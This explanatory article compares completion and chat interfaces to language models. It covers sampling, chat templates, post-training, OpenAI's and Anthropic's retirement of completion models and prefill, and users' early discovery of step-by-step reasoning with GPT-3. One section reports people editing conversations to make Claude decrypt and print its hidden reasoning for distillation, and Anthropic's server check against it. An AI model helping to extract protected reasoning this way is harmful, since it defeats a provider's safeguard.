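# Completion and chat interfaces to language models: what each lets users discover

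## What is the difference between a completion interface and a chat interface?

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts how it continues. People use these models through two main interfaces. A completion interface takes any string of text and returns a continuation. A chat interface takes a list of messages, each labeled with its sender, and returns the assistant's next message. OpenAI first sold access to its model GPT-3 in 2020 through a completion interface, but from late 2022 most companies offered their models as chat assistants. People tend to try different experiments with each interface, so it matters which one they used while working out what the models were good for. But the models' training and the rules around them also changed over the same years, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in separating the effects of these changes from those of the interface.

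### How a model produces text

The model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it has generated a paragraph or a page. The user's starting text is called the prompt.

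The probabilities come from pretraining. According to the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), the model predicts what follows a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters when the prediction is wrong, over trillions of tokens for the largest models. A model with only this training is a base model. O'Reilly's *Moving Toward Chat*, a chapter of a textbook on prompting, says that a base model given the first half of a document produces a plausible second half.

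Sampling temperature sets how far the draw may stray from the likeliest token. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model completes "Time is a" with "river" 60% of the time, "thief" 30% and "loom" 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "river" to 78% and reduces "loom" to 2%, while raising it to 2 reduces "river" to 47% and raises "loom" to 19%. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its completion interface, allows temperatures from 0 to 2. The interface can also return the log probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each step, so a user can see which other words the model might have produced.

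Few-shot prompting means placing a few worked examples in the prompt. If a user writes three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model is likely to continue with a French word. The model's parameters don't change. When OpenAI (2020) launched its interface, it described this as a way to "program" the model and said that how well it worked depended on the complexity of the task.

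Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the usual account, people first write example answers and the model trains on those. Raters then choose between pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers use ratings from other AI systems, or rewards for completing a task. Post-training has a large effect on behaviour. The University of New Mexico gave an 8-billion-parameter base model from Mistral the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The output was a page from a homework-help site, with user names, timestamps from November 2013 and a button for adding an answer. This was a reasonable continuation, since such a sentence might appear on a page like that, but it didn't answer the prompt.

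### One request in three forms

Take the request "write a metaphor about time".

The bare request is a poor prompt for a base model because, as the homework page illustrates, the most likely next line may be another exercise. A practised user instead writes the opening of a document in which a metaphor would naturally come next, such as a page headed "From a watchmaker's notebook" that begins "Time is". The document contains no request and no assistant, and the model continues the text. A different opening, such as the last verse of a country song or a footnote in a physics lecture, would produce a different sort of metaphor.

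A user can give a chat-trained model the five words alone. The model will usually answer, because post-training has made an answer the likely continuation of an instruction. But the string does not mark where the instruction ends or whose words come next.

The third form is the one that chat products use. Software wraps the request in a chat template, the fixed markers that turn role-labelled messages into a single string. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, print the templates of five models. With the metaphor request put in place of their own prompt, the string for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct consists of these pieces, in this order:

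1. a marker for the start of the text
2. a header that holds the word "user", with a marker on either side of it
3. the request, "Write a metaphor about time."
4. a marker that ends the turn
5. a second header, the same as the earlier one except that it holds the word "assistant"

The string ends there, and the model continues it. Other models use different markers. The template that Yun and colleagues print for Alibaba's Qwen model begins with a system message, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.", so the user's five words come after two sentences that the user may never have seen. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists a DeepSeek chat model whose template uses ordinary words as labels. It consists of "User:", the request, a blank line, and "Assistant:", which anyone could type into a completion interface by hand.

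A chat model still continues text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that maintains the most widely used library for open models, calls it the "critical insight" that models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they have had chat training. The template makes the continuation start just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the guide warns, the model may carry on with the user's message instead of replying to it. A long conversation is also one growing document. Microsoft's *Work with chat completions models*, a manual for developers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, explains that the model has no memory, so the developer's program must resend the whole transcript with every new question.

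The markers have no natural meaning, and their effect comes from the training that used them. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that were built from the same Mistral base model but use different markers, and says that either model would perform far worse with the wrong ones.

### What the user gets to choose

| Choice | Completion interface | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Anything the user can begin: a poem, a log file, a forum thread, source code | A transcript of a conversation with an assistant |
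| Who is speaking | Anyone the text introduces, or nobody | One of a few roles, such as system, user and assistant |
| Whose turn the model writes next | Whichever turn the prompt breaks off in, the user's own included | The assistant's |
| First words of the reply | The user can write them as the end of the prompt | The model produces them, unless the provider allows prefill |

A chat user can ask for a forum thread, and the model will write one as an assistant's answer to that request. Experiments could test whether the result differs much from what a model writes when it continues an existing thread in a completion interface.

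A completion interface has some features with no obvious counterpart in a conversation. If a user sends no prompt to OpenAI's version, the model generates text as if from the beginning of a new document. With one of the models, a user can also supply the text before and after a gap and have the model fill it in.

Chat developers have more room than the table suggests. Microsoft shows them how to do few-shot prompting by writing earlier assistant turns that the model never produced. They cannot assemble the template string themselves on that service, since requests that contain special markers can return an error. Prefill, where the developer writes the opening of the assistant's reply and the model continues it, restores the capability in the last row of the table. In Hugging Face's example, the developer opens the reply with the first characters of a structured data record, so the model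 returns a record instead of a paragraph describing one. These options depend on the provider. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's changelog, Anthropic's Claude models from version 4.6 on do not support prefill.

Nothing about a conversation requires a provider to fix the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings, while Anthropic's *Release notes* still describe requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that set one. The loss of that control on Opus 4.7 is a product decision rather than an effect of chat.

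### Format, training and rules

Three things separate GPT-3 as OpenAI first offered it from a present-day assistant, apart from the sheer improvement in the models.

The format is how the text sent to the model is arranged. Anyone with a copy of an open model can change the format from one request to the next without changing the model. Training changes the model's parameters, so its effects persist, at least in part, whatever text the user sends. The rules are the provider's decisions about who may use a model and for what, and the means of enforcing those decisions.

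Refusals don't fit neatly on either side of this division. A company sets the rules for which requests its model should decline, but the model's tendency to decline comes from post-training and is stored in its parameters. A content filter is a separate check outside the model. Microsoft's interface reports the filter's result in its own field and returns a distinct code when the filter has removed text. Experimenters need to know whether the model or the filter was responsible when they get nothing useful back, though other users may not know or care.

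The three also did not always appear together. OpenAI restricted what people could build with the completion interface from the start. In 2020 it reviewed every application before launch, asked how open-ended each one was, and cut off uses such as harassment and spam. It considered applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts especially open to misuse. OpenAI also offered instruction-trained models through the completion interface. When it later labelled that interface "legacy", the models it was retiring included davinci-instruct-beta, and the replacements included gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

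Format and training are harder to separate, partly because the model learns the chat template's markers and its assistant behavior from the same examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, notes that every stage of post-training relies on the chat template to format its data. As a result, the markers can later cue the assistant behavior.

Experiments can still separate the two, because a base model and its chat-trained descendant can each run with or without a template. That makes four combinations:

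| | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Plain text completion | Role markers around the text, with little or no training on what they mean |
| Chat-trained model | A plain instruction, as in the second form of the metaphor request | The usual chat assistant |

The two rows within a column differ only in training, and the two columns within a row differ only in format. A base model's completions and an assistant's replies differ in both, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

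*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) shows how comparing only base models without a template and chat-trained models with one can mislead. Maczan put questions that invite self-description to eight pairs of open models and had another model score the replies. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of replies from the base models, 36% from the chat-trained models without a template and 53% from the same models with one, so training and template both raised the rate. Claims to feel or wonder rose from 5.5% to 15% with training, then fell to 1% when the template was added. Comparing only the first and last of these figures would have shown a small decline and missed the rise from training. The exact figures may not carry over to larger systems, because the study used only ten questions and models with at most 9 billion parameters. Maczan also didn't test the base models with a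 template, so the results don't show whether the template would have any effect without the training.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tests base and instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models, each with and without the chat template, on agreement with a reference ordering. The instruction-trained models agreed more closely in both formats. The template changed the size of the margins, substantially for two of the models, but not the direction of the result. The design is the right one, though the results are point estimates from an appendix.

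Most of what people notice about chat assistants comes from one combination of model and interface, a post-trained model used through a chat template. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined an example from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked fifteen models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to "Write a metaphor about time", fifty times each, and found a river in 80.5% of the 750 replies. They dispute the earlier paper's claim that the replies fall into just two clusters, but not its claim that the river dominates. Their count cannot show whether the river is so common because of the chat template, post-training or the books and web pages the models were first trained on.

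The history of commercial products has the same weakness on a larger scale. Companies changed the format, the training and the rules while also releasing stronger models, so a use that was popular in 2021 but not in 2024 could have declined for any of these reasons. The four-way comparison helps separate only the effects of format and training. To test the effect of refusals, an experimenter needs something like a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has no training to refuse, and the laboratories that make such models mostly don't release them.

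### User-found uses and emergent abilities

A user-found use is one that users discovered and that the model's makers had not planned or announced. OpenAI expected such uses in 2020. It said it was controlling access to its models partly because it was hard to predict what people would do with them, and it hoped for products that were "hard to imagine today".

The phrase is easy to confuse with "emergent abilities", which in the research literature usually means abilities that appear as models grow. The University of New Mexico describes them as capabilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that nobody designed in and that smaller models did not reliably have. Researchers establish that an ability is emergent in this sense by comparing models of different sizes, whereas showing that users found a use requires checking what the makers had announced and who tried it first. Makers may discover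 an emergent ability in their own tests before any customer sees the model. Users can also find a use that the makers of a small model overlooked and that doesn't depend on scale.

The choice of interface mainly affects which uses users discover for a model. Putting a chat window in front of a finished model changes which strings people can send and which ones they think to try, without changing the model's parameters.

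## How did chat replace completion?

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its Completions API, which let outside programs send text to GPT-3. It scheduled the last models built for that API to shut down in September 2026. Over those six years the format, the training and the rules changed at different times, so the effect of each change is easier to identify at some steps than at others.

### From typed dialogues to ChatGPT

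A base model can play an assistant without further training. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described one way to do this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote fourteen sample conversations between a person and a helpful, polite assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and put them before the user's question. The base model then answered in the assistant's voice because it was continuing the pattern of the sample conversations.

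The sample conversations took up much of the text the model could read at once, so the researchers also trained a model to behave as if the conversations were in its prompt when they were not. This training put the assistant's behavior in the model's parameters instead of the prompt.

OpenAI made instruction-trained models the default on its Completions API in January 2022. These models descended from InstructGPT, whose answers human raters had preferred to GPT-3's. Developers still sent a plain string and got a continuation back, and they could switch between base and instruction-trained models by changing the model name in the request. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives the same price for both kinds at every size, from $0.40 per million tokens for the smallest pair to $20 for the base model davinci and the instruction-trained text-davinci-003. For a while, customers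 could see the effect of instruction training with the format and price held fixed. The comparison was imperfect because OpenAI built the later instruction-trained models on a newer base model than davinci.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, abruptly changed how the general public encountered language models. Its users got a chat-trained model, a message box and a set of usage rules, but they couldn't choose a base model or write the start of the reply. Most of them had never used the Completions API, so they didn't lose any options they'd had before. But ChatGPT led millions of people to think of a language model as a chatbot, when they might otherwise have first used one to complete text, or never used one at all.

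Developers got the same design in March 2023, when OpenAI introduced the Chat Completions API.

### The withdrawal of code-davinci-002

In the same month, OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002, the strongest of its Codex models. OpenAI had trained these models heavily on code and offered them mainly to programmers. But code-davinci-002 was also a base model, and researchers used it for reasoning tasks unrelated to programming. OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that the shutdown was set for 23 March.

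In *OpenAI's Policies Hinder Reproducible Research on Language Models* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected to the model's withdrawal. Published papers had reported results from the model, and nobody outside OpenAI could rerun those experiments once it was gone. Switching to a newer model wouldn't help, because a different model gives different results. Researchers couldn't keep a copy either, because they only had access to the model through OpenAI's servers.

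OpenAI responded by letting researchers keep using code-davinci-002 if they applied through its research access programme. Its list of retired models fits this account, since the model appears there twice, once with the March 2023 date and once among the base models that OpenAI shut down on 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, retired its version later, on 14 June 2024.

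The concession addressed the complaint about reproducing known results. It did less to help people discover new uses, because a hobbyist or small company with no research project to describe had no obvious claim to access. The concession changed the rule about who could use the model, but not the model's format or training.

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice.

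### The July 2023 notice

On 6 July 2023 OpenAI labelled the Completions API "legacy" and recommended that developers move to chat. It announced three replacement models for the older API the same day, but had no plans to release other new public models there.

OpenAI gave several reasons. It said it had learned that more structured prompts often produced better results, but its notice included no test results to support this. The chat interface could handle both conversations and "the vast majority of previous use cases", and separate fields for instructions and user text lowered the risk that a user's text would override the developer's instructions. OpenAI also wanted to make better use of its computing capacity, which is a reason to retire old models regardless of their interface.

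OpenAI reported that Chat Completions, then four months old, accounted for 97% of its "API GPT usage". This is strong evidence that most of the traffic had moved to chat, though OpenAI did not say whether it was counting requests, tokens or customers.

The usage figure is much weaker evidence that developers preferred the chat format. OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-4, was a chat model, and so was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, compared with $20 per million for text-davinci-003. A developer who didn't care about the format would have switched to save 90% or more. The figure also measures volume, so one popular customer-service product could outweigh thousands of people trying odd things with a base model. An application that users discover starts as a tiny share of traffic, so a company that plans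 around usage shares could retire the completion interface before anyone noticed it.

OpenAI acknowledged two gaps in the chat interface. Unlike the completion interface, it could not yet return log probabilities, and its replies had too much "chattiness", which OpenAI hoped to reduce by making the models easier to steer. Engineers could add log probabilities without changing the model. But chattiness comes at least partly from training, so developers who wanted bare text would still have a reason to stay with completion if only the interface changed.

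The notice also affected customers who had fine-tuned the old models, meaning that they had supplied example texts and OpenAI had adjusted a copy of a model to fit them. These customers had until 4 January 2024 to fine-tune replacements, and OpenAI conceded that the move would be "challenging" for them.

### The end of OpenAI's completion models

The retirements came in stages. The last column of the table gives the replacement that OpenAI recommended for each model.

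| Model | Kind | Shutdown date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, curie | Base | 4 January 2024 | davinci-002 |
| ada, babbage | Base | 4 January 2024 | babbage-002 |
| text-davinci-003 and its predecessors | Instruction-trained | 4 January 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| davinci-002, babbage-002 | Base | 28 September 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Instruction-trained | 28 September 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |
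| gpt-3.5-turbo-completions | Chat model under a completion name | 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-terra |
| gpt-4-completions, gpt-4-turbo-completions | Chat models under completion names | 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-sol |

In 2024 OpenAI replaced one base model with another. On 26 September 2025 it announced further shutdowns for 2026, citing declining usage, and recommended chat-trained models in place of base models. Customers who followed that advice changed both the training and the format at once, and OpenAI had no base model left to offer them instead. Microsoft had already retired davinci-002 and babbage-002 on 27 January 2025 and named no replacement for either.

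The October 2026 entries are alternative names for existing chat models. They suggest that some customers could use GPT-4 through the completion interface despite the 2023 policy.

The shutdowns appear to have gone ahead as planned. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns began with models due to close in December and no longer included any of these models, though this does not confirm that they closed. Some customers may be able to keep a model after its public shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, but that is unlikely to help someone who only wants to experiment.

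OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new work. On 7 May 2026, it stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it extended the restriction to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can run their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

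Fine-tuning gave customers some control over training. A customer who disliked the assistant's manner could train a version on poems, log files or transcripts to recover some of the freedom that the chat format had removed. OpenAI ended this option for the base models first. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for davinci-002 and babbage-002 on 28 October 2024, almost two years before it shut the models down.

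### Anthropic's path from completions to Messages

Anthropic's public models were assistants from the start, so its move away from completion was mainly a change of format.

Its early interface, Text Completions, took a single string. The developer wrote any background instructions first, then the label "Human:" and the question, then the label "Assistant:", and the model wrote its reply after that. Askell and colleagues had used much the same labels to make a base model act as an assistant. Anything the developer added after the last label became the start of the reply.

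The newer Messages API puts the instructions and each turn into separate fields. Anthropic's *Upgrading to the Messages API* gives four reasons to switch: Messages could process images, returned more helpful errors, could check requests more thoroughly, and was the only way to use the Claude 3 models, released in 2024. Developers who wanted Anthropic's best models therefore had little choice but to switch.

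Anthropic then retired the last models that supported Text Completions, Claude 1 in November 2024 and Claude 2 in July 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. In August 2026 it removed support for the interface from its Python library, which many developers use to call Claude. The same release removed the library's settings for temperature and related sampling controls.

At first the Messages API left developers a good deal of freedom. In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed its rules on turn order, so conversations no longer had to begin with a user message. Developers could also still use prefill. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response*, still online in October 2025, recommended it for skipping preambles, forcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. It said a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" poor results. Prefill did not work with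 extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

### The end of prefill

Anthropic dropped prefill with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, so a request that ends with a partial assistant message now returns an error. The same restriction applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February. Anthropic's migration guidance applies it to Claude 4.6 models in general, and *Model Migration Guide*, a checklist for developers who are changing Claude versions, names both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Secondary accounts disagree about Sonnet 4.6, probably because Anthropic's *Claude Platform* notes for its release day don't mention prefill. Claude Fable 5, released in June, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, have the same restriction.

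Anthropic announced the change without giving a reason. It pointed developers to structured outputs, a feature that forces a reply to follow a specified data format and that had left testing a week before Opus 4.6 appeared. This covers one of the uses in the old guide, but it doesn't help someone who wants the model to continue a half-finished sentence, because the developer can specify only the reply's format, not its opening words.

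One exception shows that the newer models can still continue a partial reply. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for the interface, explains that if a safety filter stops a Claude model partway through an answer, the developer may send the unfinished text to a substitute model with a one-time code from the refusal. The code allows that one prefill even if the substitute model normally rejects prefills. The general ban is therefore a rule that Anthropic's servers enforce, and neither the chat format nor the models' training requires it.

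Some older models still accept prefill, but Anthropic is retiring them. It scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 for 22 January 2027. Haiku 4.5 is the only model from before the 4.6 generation without a published retirement date.

### Checks on edited conversations

Chat developers can also change earlier messages, because their program resends the transcript. Anthropic began to limit this in September 2026.

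The limit works through thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of Claude's reasoning before an answer. The developer's program receives these blocks and sends them back with the next message. Anthropic's servers now check whether the instructions, available tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced each block. If anything has changed, the request fails. The developer can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, but the model then answers without that reasoning, often at a higher cost.

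Anthropic did give a reason for this in *Preserved thinking*, which reports that people were editing conversations to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning, then using that reasoning to train competing models. Anthropic describes this practice, called distillation, as happening on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. It also accepts that editing earlier turns has legitimate uses, such as shortening a long conversation or changing the tools partway through.

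The check began with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and at first applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August. Anthropic then applied it to three more models on the same terms. It extended the check to every account with the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The restriction limits developers less than the end of prefill did. They can still edit earlier messages if they give up the model's earlier reasoning, and they can still start with an invented conversation that contains no thinking blocks. But it becomes harder to change one earlier message, leave the model's reasoning in place and see how the next answer differs. Researchers could use such experiments to study how a model's reasoning affects its behaviour, and Anthropic's rule restricts them in the same way as attempts to copy the model.

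### Where to find a base model in late 2026

OpenAI no longer sells public access to a base model, and Anthropic never has. Base models are now available mainly as open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. A user who runs one has all the choices that a completion interface offers.

Several large releases from 2025 include a base version:

- Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published one for Kimi K2 in July, with about a trillion parameters.
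- DeepSeek published one for its V3.1 model in August.
- The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November with its base models, its training data and snapshots from partway through training, which makes it especially useful for working out what each stage of training did.

Other developers have withheld some of their base models. Alibaba released base versions of most of the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025 but not of the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025 only in post-trained form. The researcher Jack Morris briefly trained the smaller one on ordinary web text and got it to continue documents again. But this model is an altered assistant and may differ from the base model that OpenAI kept.

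An open-weight model has a large advantage over a hosted one because nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Had code-davinci-002 been open-weight, its retirement would have inconvenienced researchers without stopping their work. But a trillion-parameter model needs expensive hardware, so most people depend on a company to run it, and hosting companies may favour chat models because more customers want them. Microsoft retired the base versions of Meta's Llama 2 from its catalogue in June 2025 and suggested instruction-trained Llama models as replacements.

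Recent base models also differ somewhat from the GPT-3 of 2020. The web now contains many chatbot transcripts, and some developers add question-and-answer text to the later stages of pretraining. A base model from 2025 may therefore respond like an assistant before anyone has trained it to, which complicates comparisons between base models and their chat versions. Outsiders cannot make that comparison at all for the strongest commercial models, because the companies have not released the base versions.

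## What uses did people find for GPT-3 as a text completer?

In the summer of 2020, people had two main ways to use GPT-3. Programmers and writers whom OpenAI had approved could send it text through the Completions API. Others could play AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose "Dragon" mode ran on a version of the model. Both groups posted their results on blogs, Twitter and message boards. Their best-known discovery was that GPT-3 did arithmetic better when it wrote out the steps, and companies now train their models to write out steps.

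Most of the evidence comes from case reports, in which someone tried a prompt, liked the result and published it. Such a report can show that GPT-3 could do something, but not how often the prompt worked or how many people had tried and failed.

### How AI Dungeon players got GPT-3 to do arithmetic

*2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a history of the game, traces it to a hackathon in spring 2019. Its creator, Nick Walton, had been playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a computer to act as the dungeon master, who decides what happens when a player tries something. He used GPT-2, OpenAI's much smaller predecessor to GPT-3. A player typed what their character did or said, and the model continued the story. Players could also write their own opening instead of using a ready-made setting.

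OpenAI had already found that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication beyond the simplest problems. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, credits early users of AI Dungeon and the API with finding a way around this in July 2020. GPT-3 usually got the answer wrong when asked for it outright, but often got it right when users set up a scene in which the player asked a fictional character to work through the problem one step at a time.

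These characters included Holo, a wolf spirit from the anime series *Spice and Wolf*, and Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. Users also got GPT-3 to guess an answer and check it, or to try one candidate after another until one fitted.

Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list in date order, includes anonymous threads from the video game board of the forum 4chan, followed by two Twitter posts of 17 July 2020 from a user called kleptid. In the second, kleptid wrote that teaching GPT-3 to loop through possible answers "also seems to work". The directory dates the 4chan threads only to 2020, but its order suggests that they came first. The same year, a Hacker News commenter reported that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

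Alex Reisner told the story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, in "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". The Twitter posts show that the discovery was made before 2022, and Google's paper on the technique appeared in January 2022. At least one online retelling wrongly dates the discovery to 2022 and the paper to 2023.

### Robertson's experiment

The fullest contemporary account is Zachary Robertson's *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). He used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest and finding that sum the same way.

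Robertson first asked GPT-3 how to do this in two steps. In its explanation of the first step, the program took an item from an empty list. Robertson asked how anyone could do that. GPT-3 replied that it was impossible and that the program would crash. Robertson then asked it to explain the algorithm again.

The next stage used two sessions, one to return the first number on the list and the other to keep the running total. The first worked well. The second could do simple additions but struggled with large ones, and in one attempt it "almost learned to carry". The complete run Robertson published included two re-rolls, in which he discarded a continuation that didn't answer the question and generated another.

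Robertson thought that any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce this. A reader pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon and got a muddled answer that began by counting the items and ended by recommending a function called recursive_sum(). The reader had also tried other people's celebrated prompts and got nothing nearly as impressive. Robertson replied that the reader had probably given up too early, since the point was to keep teaching the model after a poor answer. He also admitted that finding the right prompts was hard and he had almost quit several times.

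Robertson supplied much of the intelligence here. He noticed the empty-list mistake, chose how to divide the work and decided which answers to discard. Another reader had trouble telling which lines were his and which were GPT-3's. His experiment shows that GPT-3 could carry out many of the steps with guidance, but not that it could solve the problem on its own.

### Why writing out the steps helps

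GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the next token has to be the answer, all the work must fit into one pass through the model. If the model writes an intermediate result first, it can use that result in later passes, so the text serves as working memory.

Gwern gives a simple model of the benefit. Suppose a problem has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

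P(correct) = p^n.

If a model has an independent probability p of getting each step right, its chance of getting five steps right is about 59% when p = 0.9 and 95% when p = 0.99. Breaking a problem into easy steps raises p, and a modest rise in p makes a large difference over several steps. This may also explain why small language models gained little from the technique, since they made too many mistakes even on easy steps. Gwern put the threshold for benefiting at roughly 80 billion parameters.

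Gwern suggests that GPT-3 needed the wolf spirit because people rarely show their working in ordinary writing, so a base model predicts an immediate answer. On this account, the players got GPT-3 to write out its working by setting up a scene in which one character asks another to explain something, which makes an explanation the likely continuation.

### From the game to the research papers

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited both Robertson and kleptid and replaced the fictional scene with one general sentence: "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They tried it by asking GPT-3 for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x*x. GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but then answered 27 instead of 81. Because GPT-3 worked in steps but still got the answer wrong, this example is weaker evidence than the later measurements.

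In November 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, for which they trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" for tasks such as long addition and predicting what a program would do. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022, about eighteen months after the AI Dungeon posts.

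Wei and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, with or without the reasoning that led to each answer. The published version reports results for PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PaLM solved about 18% when the examples gave only answers and 57% when they also gave the reasoning. OpenAI had reported in 2021 that a system it trained specially for such problems scored 55%, and that a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

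Later in 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google showed that the examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" before an instruction-trained GPT-3 model's answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

The players were clearly earlier, and the papers added measurements that the players' screenshots lacked. But saying that the players "invented AI reasoning" goes too far. Researchers had trained a model to write out its reasoning for algebra problems as early as 2017, and the players discovered that a large language model could do something similar with only a change of prompt. Today's reasoning models also get much of their ability from further training. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of what those models are doing as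 far from settled, even though one of them had recently solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

### Web pages, parodies and conversations with the dead

Gwern (2020) collected many of the other early demonstrations:

- Sharif Shameem described parts of a web page in plain English, such as five buttons with random colours and numbers, and GPT-3 wrote the code. The code often worked or needed only small fixes.
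- Jordan Singer built an add-on for the design program Figma that turned descriptions into interface layouts. It apparently used a small layout language that GPT-3 picked up from a few examples in the prompt.
- Andrew Mayne held conversations with historical figures such as the mathematician Ada Lovelace, and had GPT-3 summarise films in emoji.
- Paras Chopra made a sort of search engine that answered a question and gave a Wikipedia address as the source. GPT-3 was not looking anything up, so both the answer and the address were predictions and either could be wrong.
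- Gwern himself produced literary parodies, including versions of *Harry Potter* in the styles of other writers.

Not all of these uses were strictly user discoveries, because OpenAI's launch page had already shown chatbots, code completion and question-based search of Wikipedia. Shameem and Chopra extended uses that OpenAI had advertised, and the conversation with Lovelace used GPT-3 as a chatbot with a more interesting personality. Step-by-step arithmetic is a much better example of a user discovery. Gwern says that nobody predicted it and that users found it by experimenting after the model's release.

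### Writing a document instead of a request

Getting these results often took some skill. Early users had to design a text so that the model's continuation would do the job they wanted, and they called this "prompt programming."

Gwern advised users to imagine that a person had already written the text they wanted and to ask how it would begin. For a simple summary, he suggested introducing the passage with a remark that a second grader had asked what it meant. To get an essay in his own style, he wrote a heading that announced a new essay by Gwern Branwen and named his website. The model could infer the subject, tone and likely reader from such a heading.

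GPT-3 could also infer the wrong things from a prompt. When Gwern introduced poems as the work of an artificial intelligence, GPT-3 wrote the poems and then explained neural networks. It added discussions, of the kind often found in articles about computer poetry, in which eminent researchers argued that such systems could never be creative.

If the heading wasn't enough, the user could write the first words of the answer. A request for the plot of *Harry Potter* in the style of Ernest Hemingway might produce a dozen rude reviews of modern literature, or a summary in Chinese. Gwern solved this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody. GPT-3 finished it and then produced dozens more, each paired with the name of a work. His opening ruled out the reviews and set the style, so he was giving GPT-3 instructions as well as doing part of the writing.

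Users could also write prompts with several speakers. Reynolds and McDonell recommended a dialogue between a teacher and a student to get thorough explanations and honest corrections. If the user only told GPT-3 to point out mistakes, it might write a comic scene in which one speaker always said the other was wrong. Another of their prompts described an "Expert Generator" that would find the person best qualified to answer a question. GPT-3 selected Elon Musk to answer a question about how to make advanced AI safe, and the narrator was surprised that the machine hadn't chosen a philosopher or computer scientist.

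One of their techniques needed much finer control, because they wanted the model to reason at length but finish with an answer that a program could read. After every token, their program calculated how likely the model was to write "Thus, the correct answer is" next. When that probability peaked, the program inserted the phrase, and the model completed it. This works only if a developer can interrupt the model's text, add to it and see the probabilities.

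### The French translation test

Reynolds and McDonell tested one part of prompt programming quantitatively. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 translated French much better when given solved examples, and many people concluded that it was learning from them. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that the examples mostly showed GPT-3 which task to do, since a handful of sentences is too few to teach French.

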